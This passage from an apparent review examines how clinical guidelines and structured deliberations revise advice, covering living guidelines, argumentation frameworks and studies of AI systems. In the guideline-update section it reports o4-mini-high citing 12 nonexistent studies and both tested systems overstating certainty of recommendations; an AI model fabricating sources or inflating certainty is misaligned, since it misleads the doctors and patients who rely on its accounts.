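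The trigger for revising a recommendation became stricter as evidence accumulated. *Living methods for living guidelines* (White, Turner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team at first used any study that compared treatments, even a small observational one. From September 2020 it mostly limited itself to randomised trials, and later to trials strong enough, alone or together, to support a recommendation for or against a treatment. By 2023 it acted only on evidence likely to change a recommendation's direction or certainty. A small trial can move an estimate a long way when there are few others but hardly at all when there are many, so the stricter trigger makes sense for the same reason threshold analysis does.

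Sometimes the advice needed to change because the virus had changed. Trials had found that certain antibody drugs worked against early strains, but laboratory studies then suggested that the drugs did not neutralise newer variants. The trials had not been wrong, but the world had changed, so the advice needed what Katsuno and Mendelzon call an update. The team began to consider laboratory evidence that it would not previously have used.

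This approach depends on continued funding. Searching alone took about 15 hours a week in 2020 and 2021. Government funding ended in late 2022, the evidence team shrank by two-thirds, and the Taskforce retired the guideline in August 2023. An assistant that finds the last version online therefore needs to check its date rather than rely on the word "living" in its title.

### How long recommendations last

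McFarlane and colleagues measured how long recommendations on COVID-19 lasted before NICE updated or withdrew them. They followed 1,182 recommendations from all 26 of NICE's living guidelines on the disease between March 2020 and August 2022, counting each revised version as a new recommendation.

| Type of recommendation | Number | Median life (days) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,182 | 739 |
| How to organise services | 620 | 739 |
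| Patient experience | 110 | 733 |
| Diagnosis | 146 | 368 |
| Interventions | 296 | 354 |
| Drug interventions | 205 | 335 |
| Non-drug interventions | 80 | 775 |
| Interventions supported by quantitative research | 58 | 205 |

The 1,074 recommendations based on consensus alone also lasted a median of 739 days. Groups this different would be unlikely to have such similar medians if each recommendation had lasted until new evidence contradicted it.

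The way the study counted withdrawals probably explains this. If NICE withdrew a recommendation or a whole guideline, or merged it into another, the study counted that as a "major" update. Withdrawing one guideline would therefore count as a major update to all its recommendations on the same day. McFarlane and colleagues note that withdrawals were common among recommendations about organising services, which made up more than half of the total. They don't report the number of withdrawals, but the overall median of 739 days probably reflects when NICE retired its early pandemic guidelines more than when the advice became wrong.

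Other updates did not change the advice either. A new evidence review counted as a major update even if the recommendation stayed the same, and a corrected link or clearer sentence counted as a minor one. The median of 354 days for interventions is more informative than the 739 days, but it includes these updates too. The 205 days for interventions supported by quantitative research may be the closest estimate of how quickly new studies supersede old ones. But it covers only 58 recommendations, from a period when research on a new disease was appearing unusually fast.

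Conventional guidelines change much more slowly. Martínez García and colleagues studied nine NICE guidelines and found a median of 7.2 years between versions. Even when it updated them, NICE did not formally review the evidence for 71 percent of the 1,106 original recommendations. Of the 229 it did review, it deleted 124, replaced 78 and left 27 unchanged.

This does not mean that nearly 90 percent of the reviewed advice had been wrong. These were partial updates, so NICE chose which parts to review, presumably those most likely to need changes. Some deleted recommendations were outside the guideline's new scope. Among the 33 replacements with a recorded reason, 21 reflected new evidence and 11 reflected only a change in writing style.

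Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) provide a better test of how often panels keep strong recommendations. They tracked 619 recommendations from 11 American cardiology guidelines into each guideline's next version, all from the class for treatments and procedures that doctors "should" use. The panels had kept 80 percent, weakened or reversed 9 percent and omitted 11 percent. A panel may omit advice because it has become routine, so an omission isn't necessarily a reversal.

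Panels were more likely to keep recommendations with better evidence. They kept 90.5 percent of those supported by several randomised trials, 81.0 percent of those supported by one trial or observational data, and 73.7 percent of those supported by opinion. The share kept ranged from 15 to 94 percent across guidelines. After adjusting for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that the odds of a recommendation being weakened, reversed or omitted were 3.1 times as high for those based on opinion, and 3.5 times as high for those based on one trial or observational data, as for those based on several trials.

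Recommendations based on a single trial or observational evidence therefore seem to have been no more durable than those based on opinion. Durability doesn't prove that a recommendation is correct, because panels can also be slow to revise. But an assistant that knows what kind of evidence supports a strong recommendation could give users a rough idea of how likely the recommendation is to last.

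### Revising too soon and revising too late

Martínez García and colleagues warn that frequent revisions make recommendations difficult to put into practice. Cheyne, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?*, add that guidelines shouldn't change faster than hospitals can rewrite their local procedures. Both warnings are reasonable, but neither paper measures how much confusion frequent updates cause.

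There is better evidence that acting on early studies can lead to reversals. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published an analysis of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 that was retracted within weeks because of doubts about the data. McDonald and Turner report that the Australian Taskforce also removed several hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin studies from its guidelines after problems emerged with the studies' methods.

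Childbirth advice during the COVID-19 pandemic shows the benefit of waiting before acting on early reports. Homer, Roach and colleagues (2022), in *The National COVID‐19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce*, describe one early report that advised against skin-to-skin contact between mothers with COVID-19 and their newborns, and another that recommended separating them. The Taskforce's panel instead supported normal contact, with masks and hand hygiene, and its advice was the same in 2022. If the panel had followed the early reports, it would have kept mothers from their babies and would probably have had to reverse its advice later.

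Clinicians seemed to trust the Taskforce's guidelines despite the frequent updates. In an evaluation in late 2020, when the Taskforce was updating them about once a week, the vast majority of respondents rated them very or extremely trustworthy. But health professionals are used to seeing evidence change. Patients might react differently, especially if an assistant presented each version as certain.

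Guideline updates are often late outside emergencies. Shekelle and colleagues summarise an earlier check of 17 guidelines from a US government agency. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, only three were still valid, and the reviewers could not reach a conclusion about the last. They advised re-evaluating guidelines at least every three years. The Dutch surgeons had planned to update theirs after five years but began after eight, mainly because they had limited time and resources.

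None of these studies measured how many patients were harmed by outdated advice or by premature changes, so they can't establish which mistake is worse in general. In a particular case, the answer depends partly on how much the new evidence changes the comparison between the options. Suppose 10,000 people a year start a drug, and new evidence suggests that another drug would prevent one more stroke per 1,000 patients. If the evidence is right, waiting six months for a larger trial would result in about five preventable strokes. The panel might accept that to avoid a premature change. If the other drug would prevent 20 more strokes per 1,000, the same delay would result in about 100, and the panel would need a much stronger reason to wait.

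Living guidelines also make early mistakes less harmful, because a panel can correct them sooner. Cheyne and colleagues say that panels are more willing to make a recommendation on uncertain evidence when they know they can revisit it within weeks or months. This could lead to more reversals than waiting for strong evidence, but it also gives doctors some guidance in the meantime. Counting only reversals would make living guidelines look worse because it leaves out that benefit.

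Panels don't have to watch every recommendation equally closely. McDonald and Turner say that monthly searches had been more than adequate for Australia's stroke guidelines, and they doubt that daily searches are needed outside a public health emergency. Tummers and colleagues propose that each panel record which recommendations it expects to change. They expected changes to at most four of the 15 in their own guideline, usually because a technique was new or more patients of a certain kind were having surgery. Nobody has yet tested these predictions. A poor prediction could leave outdated advice in place for years, so even recommendations that seem settled need an occasional check.

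### Can AI systems propose the revisions?

In August 2025, Knauer, Greß and colleagues asked two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, to update a German guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of cancers that affect a type of white blood cell (*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, 2026). The systems received the 2021 version and searched the web for newer evidence. The human panel's drafts were confidential, and its official revision did not come out until October 2025.

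Two cancer specialists identified 30 substantive changes in the official revision. A system got one point for each change it fully predicted and half a point for each one it partly predicted.

| Part of the guideline | Official changes | o4-mini-high (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and biology | 3 | 100 | 67 |
| First treatment | 8 | 44 | 56 |
| Treatment after relapse | 6 | 67 | 50 |
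| Special situations | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Diagnosis and staging | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Radiotherapy | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 40 | 37 |

A third clinician, who did not know which system had written which proposal, gave similar overall scores of 38 and 35 percent. The systems found prominent developments, such as a new international classification of these cancers and the five-year results of a major drug trial. They missed new evidence about radiation doses and changes in the use of scans to determine how far the cancer had spread.

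Both systems also went further than the evidence justified. For example, they proposed replacing the standard drug combination with a newer one, while the human panel listed the two as alternatives. They presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard treatment, although the guideline was for German-speaking countries. This resembles the certainty inflation that Maida and colleagues found in GPT-5.2, but it could do more harm in a guideline because many doctors would follow the overstated advice.

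o4-mini-high cited 12 nonexistent studies as supporting evidence and took the wrong data from real ones 15 times. The specific trial results it gave, such as median survival times, were correct in 11 of 13 cases in the first half of its proposal but only 5 of 13 in the second. Gemini was more accurate, with 20 of its 23 results correct, but more than a fifth of its sources were news reports.

When Knauer and colleagues instead gave the systems the names of 80 landmark studies and asked for basic details of each, o4-mini-high scored 99 percent and Gemini with web search scored 95 percent. They conclude that the main difficulty is combining evidence from many sources, not retrieving it. But looking up a named study is much easier than finding which studies matter. Of the 26 new publications cited in the official revision, o4-mini-high cited three and Gemini one, so poor searching or selection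 may also have contributed.

The scores of 40 and 37 percent are also hard to judge without a human comparison. A second panel of specialists might not have predicted all 30 changes, since panels can change their advice without drawing a new conclusion from the evidence, as the Dutch guideline shows. The official revision was an extensive rewrite after four years. A living guideline needs much smaller revisions, often prompted by one study, and AI systems may be better at those. Knauer and colleagues recommend testing this, preferably with newer systems, since both of theirs date from 2025.

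The systems were more useful for checking guidelines that people had already written. In December 2025, the team had Gemini look for errors in 28 recently updated cancer guidelines and o4-mini-high check Gemini's list. People then verified each reported error, which took 10 to 15 minutes per guideline. The systems found a median of 16.5 language errors in each and several medical ones. One was a mistake in a formula for chronic myeloid leukaemia that could have led doctors to classify a high-risk patient as low-risk and choose the wrong first treatment. Another guideline still called a treatment "off-label" (outside its approved uses) after regulators had approved that use.

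The second of these errors is the kind of change that should trigger an update. The systems' part of the check cost less than 50 cents per guideline, so a guideline body could afford to repeat it every month. But finding no errors would not prove that nothing had changed, because the team did not search the 28 guidelines for errors that both systems had missed.

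## How do deliberation frameworks handle new facts and revised goals?

When a guideline panel reopens a recommendation, the rules of its discussion affect whether members consider a new fact or priority. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to write such rules precisely enough for software to follow. They study *deliberation dialogue*, a structured discussion in which participants decide together what to do. Participants share what they know and want rather than guarding their own interests as negotiators do, and they don't have to defend a proposal from the start as debaters do.

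### The eight stages of a deliberation

The best-known model comes from McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons (2007), in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*. An earlier version by Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, sets out its rules in detail. Besides questions, participants can make six kinds of statement. Suppose three partners in a clinic want to check the blood pressure of 200 patients who can't come in during working hours. They might make these statements:

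- **Action** (something the group could do): lend each patient a home monitor.
- **Goal** (a state of affairs someone wants): check as many of the 200 as possible this year.
- **Constraint** (a limit on the possible actions): spend at most $12,000.
- **Perspective** (a criterion for judging actions): the number of patients reached.
- **Fact** (a claim about the world): a monitor costs $50.
- **Evaluation** (a judgement of an action by a goal, constraint or perspective): monitors would reach all 200 patients.

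The discussion has eight stages:

1. **Open.** One partner asks how to check these patients, and another joins the discussion.
2. **Inform.** They discuss goals, constraints, perspectives and facts.
3. **Propose.** One suggests lending out monitors, and another suggests an evening clinic, which would cost $12,000 and have room for 150 patients.
4. **Consider.** They evaluate the proposals. Monitors would reach 200 patients for $10,000, so they look better.
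5. **Revise.** They can change the goals, constraints, perspectives, proposals or even the question, and check facts.
6. **Recommend.** One partner asks the others to accept a particular action.
7. **Confirm.** Everyone confirms the choice.
8. **Close.** The discussion ends.

Participants don't have to follow this order strictly, which matters when facts or goals change. They can return to any stage except Open, as long as they observe a few rules, such as discussing the background before making proposals.

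Suppose the partners recommend monitors, but before they confirm the choice, one of them learns that a reliable monitor costs $100. The budget now covers only 120 monitors, so the evening clinic would reach more patients. Before they confirm the clinic, another partner argues for giving priority to the 80 patients at high risk, 40 of whom can't leave home. The others agree, and monitors become the better option again.

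| What changes | Stages that reopen | Patients reached with monitors | Patients reached by the evening clinic | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 200 of 200 | 150 of 200 | Monitors |
| The price is $100, not $50 | Inform, Consider, Recommend | 120 of 200 | 150 of 200 | Evening clinic |
| The goal is now to reach the 80 at high risk | Revise, Consider, Recommend | 80 of 80 | 40 of 80 | Monitors |

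Both reversals are warranted, and the discussion records what caused each one. But the model doesn't guarantee that the partners will notice everything a correction affects. Each participant has a public list of the statements they stand by. The partner who gave the wrong price can delete it from his list, but his evaluation that monitors would reach all 200 patients stays there until he deletes that too. A truth maintenance system would withdraw the evaluation automatically. In this model, another partner has to ask him to justify it, which obliges him to defend or retract it.

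The model also treats participants as equals, so any of them can propose a new goal. That suits three partners better than it suits a patient and her assistant. Hitchcock and colleagues contrast their model with TRAINS, a 1990s rail-freight scheduling assistant designed to treat the human user's goal as paramount. An assistant that advises one person needs to work more like TRAINS. It can point out a drawback of her goal that she may have missed, but only she can change the goal.

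Once everyone has confirmed a choice, the discussion must close. If the price of monitors changes a month later, the partners need to start a new deliberation, and the model has no rule for when to do so. Living guidelines provide such rules through their update triggers.

### Letting new information in

Walton, Toniolo and Norman, in *Towards a Richer Model of Deliberation Dialogue*, object that the model doesn't properly account for circumstances that change during the discussion. Their example is a man whose scanner leaves a black line on every page, even after he follows the steps in the troubleshooting guide. A program acting for him would have to record this failure, or it would keep proposing the same steps. On their reading, participants in the model can add facts to their lists only in the Inform stage.

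The 2001 rules are more flexible than this criticism suggests, because participants can return to Inform from any other stage, as the partners did when they learned the real price. The criticism applies better to software based on the model. Walton and colleagues cite several systems that choose from options fixed at the start and select new proposals without using information gathered along the way.

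Their extension keeps the store of facts open until the discussion closes and adds a "disclose" move, which lets a participant volunteer a new fact at any point. They tested this move with two programs that planned disaster relief, one for a humanitarian organisation and the other for a local authority. They generated 275 pairs of plans, with 25 to 75 conflicts in each pair. In one version of the test, the programs could volunteer information, while in the other they gave supporting reasons only when asked.

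| Median result | Could volunteer information | Gave reasons only when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts solved (%) | 48 | 30 |
| Conflicts removed by abandoning a goal (%) | 24 | 43 |
| Arguments exchanged | 39 | 11 |

The programs removed a similar share of the conflicts whether or not they volunteered information, but volunteering it let them abandon fewer goals. In one exchange, the authority wanted to cut off a water supply that the organisation needed for a field hospital. The authority disclosed that the water was contaminated and added that excavators were working on the site, so the organisation moved its hospital.

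This shows that participants can miss a better plan because nobody thinks to ask for the relevant fact. People and language models might not use such facts as well as the agents did, which the team had programmed to make new plans with whatever they learned. Even so, an AI assistant that knows a drug interacts with grapefruit juice should tell the patient without waiting to be asked.

A discussion that always admits new information might never end. Walton and colleagues propose ten criteria for judging whether it has gone well enough to close, such as whether the group considered all the proposals it should have, how accurate its information was, and whether it took the participants' values into account. These criteria are sensible, but most are hard to judge from inside the discussion. The rule for medical tests in the first section suggests a simpler one, which is to stop when no fact the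 group could realistically obtain in time would change the recommendation. Once the partners decide to put high-risk patients first, monitors remain the better choice unless they cost more than $300 each, so the partners don't need to settle whether the price is $100 or $110.

New information can also add an option. Walton and Toniolo (2016), in *Deliberation, Practical Reasoning and Problem-solving*, imagine a couple choosing between a Volvo, which the woman considers safer, and a Porsche, which the man finds sportier. The couple then reads in a buying guide that the Camry has the best repair record and did well in crash tests. Since both care about cost and she cares most about safety, the Camry becomes a third option.

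An assistant that treated "Volvo or Porsche?" as a fixed question would miss the best answer. Most of the tests in earlier sections can't detect this fault because they fix the options in advance. The threshold formula has the same limitation, since it compares only treating with waiting. If a gentler treatment becomes available, the old threshold may no longer apply.

### Arguments and the attacks between them

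The eight-stage model organises a discussion but doesn't determine which side has the better case. *Argumentation frameworks* address that problem. The basic version, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. An attack is a reason to reject another argument. In simple cases, you accept an argument if nothing attacks it, or if the arguments you have already accepted attack all of its attackers.

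Consider a patient deciding whether to take the drug from earlier sections, which prevents 20 strokes and causes 10 serious bleeds for every 1,000 people who take it. At first there are two arguments:

- **A:** She should take the drug because it prevents strokes.
- **B:** She should not take it because it interacts dangerously with her antifungal medicine.

B attacks A, and nothing attacks B, so the framework accepts B and the advice is not to take the drug. Then her pharmacist provides a third argument:

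- **C:** There is no danger of an interaction because she finished the antifungal course last month.

C attacks B, the objection to A, and nothing attacks C, so the framework accepts C and rejects B. This leaves A, the original argument for taking the drug, without a surviving attacker, so the advice changes to taking it. The change requires no new evidence that the drug works.

A change of preference works differently. Suppose the only remaining objection is this one:

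- **D:** She should not take the drug because it causes serious bleeds.

A and D recommend opposite actions, so they attack each other, and neither contains a factual mistake. In a *value-based* framework, each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the person ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. If the patient cares more about avoiding strokes, D's attack fails and she should take the drug. If she then watches a friend recover from a bleed and decides that she dreads bleeding more, A's attack fails instead and she should decline the drug, even though the arguments and the trial results haven't changed.

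Ranking values has a serious weakness here because it ignores amounts. For every 1,000 people who take the drug, it prevents 20 strokes and causes 10 bleeds. Even if she considers a bleed one and a half times as bad as a stroke, those 10 bleeds are only as bad as 15 strokes, so she should take the drug. Under the framework, she would still decline because she ranks avoiding bleeds first.

In *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue*, Walton, Atkinson and colleagues prefer arguments about values to calculations of expected benefit. They note that people are bad at attaching numbers to what they care about, and that some risks are too great to accept for a small gain. They also think people often discover their preferences by reasoning about a choice, so an adviser can't collect preferences first and calculate afterwards.

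The main example is a town meeting about no-fault car insurance. Supporters say it would make premiums affordable. One opponent replies that premiums wouldn't fall, which someone can rebut with evidence from a place where they fell by 10 percent. Another objects that good drivers would pay for bad ones. Evidence about premiums can't answer this objection, because it depends on whether people care more about fairness or affordability. A third proposes more competition between insurers, which could lower premiums without being unfair. On the arguments given, the town can then reject no-fault insurance without settling which value matters more.

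This is a good case for using arguments to find out what a disagreement is about and whether another option would avoid it, but a weaker one for letting a ranking make the final choice when numbers are available. An assistant could use both arguments and numbers, first showing the patient that her decision depends on how she weighs strokes against bleeds, then telling her that the options break even if she considers a bleed twice as bad as a stroke.

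### Resolving conflicts between clinical guidelines

Patients with several diseases often fall under several clinical guidelines, which may contradict one another. *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019) describes a system that turns each recommendation into an argument. The system then adds facts about the patient, the patient's preferences between the recommended actions, and the clinician's ranking of treatment goals.

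In the simplest example, one guideline recommends an anti-inflammatory drug, such as aspirin, to reduce blood clotting. Another advises against aspirin because it makes bleeding in the stomach or gut more likely. For a patient without such bleeding, only the first recommendation attacks the other, so the system recommends the drug. If the patient is bleeding, the two attack each other, so the new fact creates a conflict without settling which recommendation to follow.

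The system's recommendation depends on the preferences of the patient and the clinician. If aspirin is the only drug available and the patient insists on having it, the system recommends aspirin. If she has no preference, the system uses the clinician's ranking of goals. If the clinician ranks avoiding more bleeding as the more important goal, the system recommends not giving aspirin.

Because the system applies the patient's preference first and uses the clinician's goals only to choose among the remaining options, it would recommend aspirin to a patient who wants it and has a bleeding stomach, however severe the bleeding. Patients are entitled to set their own objectives, but wanting a particular drug isn't an objective in itself. The patient may want aspirin because she expects it to help, and an adviser should check whether it would.

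Čyras and Oliveira also apply the system to guidelines on breast cancer and high blood pressure that disagree about exercise. Their imaginary patient has raised blood pressure and a high body temperature, and she would rather avoid intense exercise. Two sets of advice survive: light exercise, or none at all. The clinician's most important goal is to reduce pain, so the system recommends light exercise. (The published example credits both sets with reducing pain, but by the system's own rules only exercise does so. Correcting this doesn't change the result.)

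Here the system ignores information that a doctor would want. The guideline says that she *must not* exercise with a high temperature, but only that she *should* do light exercise. The system records these strengths, but its reasoning uses only whether a recommendation is for or against an action, so a firm prohibition counts for no more than a mild caution. GPT-5.2 lost similar information when it worded weak recommendations as strong ones.

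The system has an advantage over a language model because Čyras and Oliveira prove that it never recommends two actions that its rules identify as contradictory. A doctor can also inspect which argument defeated which. But a proof can't establish that the advice is good for patients, and Čyras and Oliveira did not test the system on any patients. The system also depends on someone entering every recommendation, conflict and preference correctly.

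### When the goal itself is unsettled

Sometimes a person doesn't yet know what she wants, and her goals change as she thinks about the choice. One method for working them out is *reflective equilibrium*, a term John Rawls introduced in 1971. She compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases, and when they conflict, she revises whichever she has less confidence in. She continues until they fit together.

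Suppose a patient says that living as long as possible matters most to her. Her doctor then describes a treatment that would probably give her an extra year but leave her too tired to see her grandchildren, and she finds she would refuse it. She could decide that her principle was too simple, or that she exaggerated how bad the tiredness would be. If she revises the principle, her objective has changed without any new evidence about her disease, and the advice on her other treatments may have to change too.

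This kind of change differs from goal drift because she makes it herself, for reasons she can state and accept. An adviser can still influence it: if an assistant describes only cases in which treatment leads to misery, she may settle on a different principle than if she had heard about a wider range. Two people can reach different equilibria from the same facts, so reaching one doesn't prove that someone has found the right objective. An assistant can help by including cases that count against the principle she currently favours.

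Some choices remain difficult even after this process. In what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a *hard choice*, neither option is better overall, but they aren't equally good either. Suppose someone is choosing between careers in music and law. If the two were equally good, adding $100 to the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice. It plainly wouldn't, so a hard choice is different from the tie that occurs at a decision threshold.

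L. A. Paul calls a choice *transformative* when a person can't know what an option would be like until she has lived it, and living it may change what she cares about. Having a first child is the usual example. Someone who now values her independence may care much less about it afterwards, so it is unclear whether she should decide by her present values or her future ones.

Villiger (2026) argues that AI can't supply the value that is missing in such choices. This seems right for hard choices. If a person's values rank neither music nor law above the other, predicting her income or working hours more accurately won't change that. AI can contribute more to transformative choices. A model could, in principle, predict how satisfied people like her were with having children, which is useful evidence about something she can't yet imagine. But that prediction can't determine whether her current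 values should give way to the ones she would acquire.

An assistant should still help with the parts of these decisions that depend on facts. It should also say when the facts don't settle the choice, because a firm recommendation would then rest on a weighting the person never gave it. Tests of stability need to allow for this. If a model confidently recommends music one day and law the next, its confidence may be a bigger problem than the reversal.

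### AI as a mediator between people

Groups also need help finding what they can agree on. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, is an AI mediator named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public deliberation. Participants write down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafts statements that the group might endorse. After participants criticise a draft, the system revises it. In experiments with over 5,000 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

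Critics object that this isn't deliberation in Habermas's sense, because the participants send opinions to a machine instead of giving one another reasons. This matters for judging changes of mind, because agreement after the discussion doesn't show why someone moved towards the group's statement. She might have had a good reason, such as that it answers a worry she had, or a bad one, such as that it is well written and seems popular.

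The Habermas Machine handles one kind of revision well, because it lets participants criticise a draft before they settle on it. In the eight-stage model, this corresponds to Consider and Revise. Criticising a draft is separate from checking its facts, so a group that shares a false belief could agree on a statement that repeats it. The system is therefore better evidence that AI can help people express common ground than that it can help them respond correctly to new facts.

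### Comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to separate good influence from bad by comparing it with a *deliberative poll*, a process that many people consider fair. A random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the same questions again. The organisers measure how far the average opinion has moved.

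The team took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on topics such as voting reform, climate, taxes and AI chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans chat with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their assigned policy topic, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations averaged about 10 minutes.

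Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. Chance alone would produce an association this strong about 2 percent of the time for the general political proposals and 1 percent of the time for those about chatbots. The team found no such association among people who had talked about travel, but that group was only a third as large, so its noisier averages would have made a real association harder to detect. The six models had very similar effects.

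Individual opinions became slightly more spread out after the policy conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group. In the polls, they had moved closer together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations with AI (+0.03). The difference may arise because people in a poll meet others who disagree with them, which doesn't happen in a private conversation with a chatbot.

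Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar shifts in opinion can have different causes. A chatbot could move the average in the same direction as a poll by supplying accurate facts, or by repeating whichever position appears most often in its training text. The comparison also uses averages, so it can't establish whether any particular person had a good reason to change her mind. It is most useful for detecting possible problems. If a new model moved opinions in a very different direction from the polls, researchers would have reason to investigate, but a match wouldn't prove that the model's influence was good.

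Researchers could learn more by asking people what changed their minds, checking any factual claims they cite, and correcting the false ones. People who changed their view because of a false claim should reconsider after the correction, while those who relied on other reasons could keep their new view.

### Why the AI jurors rarely changed their votes

AI agents can also deliberate with one another. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had twelve copies of a model play the jurors from the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror in a murder trial gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Each copy received the case file, a description of its character's biases, emotional triggers and arguments to raise, and, in most runs, a starting vote. The jurors voted every 12 turns, and a run ended if they agreed or if three consecutive votes produced no change.

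Ersoz tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, with three runs for each version of the experiment. The table shows the average number of times jurors changed their votes in a run.

| Version | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Characters with starting votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No starting votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Starting votes, with an instruction to keep an open mind | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Seventeen of the 18 juries failed to agree. The exception was a Llama jury without starting votes, which acquitted. Telling Llama jurors to keep an open mind tripled their number of changes, but all three juries given that instruction still ended without a verdict.

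Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human preferences, which developers use to make models safe and helpful. Comparing two models can't establish this, since GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout differ in many other ways. The instructions are a simpler explanation for part of the result. An agent told to play a prejudiced juror and given a list of arguments for conviction is following its role when it keeps voting guilty. Removing the starting votes didn't change the rest of the character.

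It is also unclear how often the jurors *should* have changed their votes. All twelve had the full case file from the start and received no new evidence during the discussion. In the film, the marks that eyeglasses left on a witness's nose change several jurors' minds at once, but Ersoz doesn't list them among the eight items of evidence in the case file. The jurors could still have learned from one another's arguments, so never changing a vote isn't ideal either. But without a standard for what the evidence justified, six changes of vote aren't necessarily better than one. Some changes may even be random, since the settings allowed considerable variation in the models' replies.

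The result seems at odds with Wang and Koch's finding that GPT-4o readily gave up its view on a moral dilemma when the prompt attributed a different one to it. Both may have the same cause, because in each case the prompt stated the model's position and the model mostly kept to it. If so, whether GPT-4o keeps or changes its view depends heavily on which view the prompt presents as the model's own.

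A more informative jury experiment would ask jurors which evidence their votes depended on, then introduce a new fact halfway through, such as proof that a witness could not have seen the murder. Jurors who had relied on the witness should reconsider, and those who had relied only on other evidence should keep their votes.
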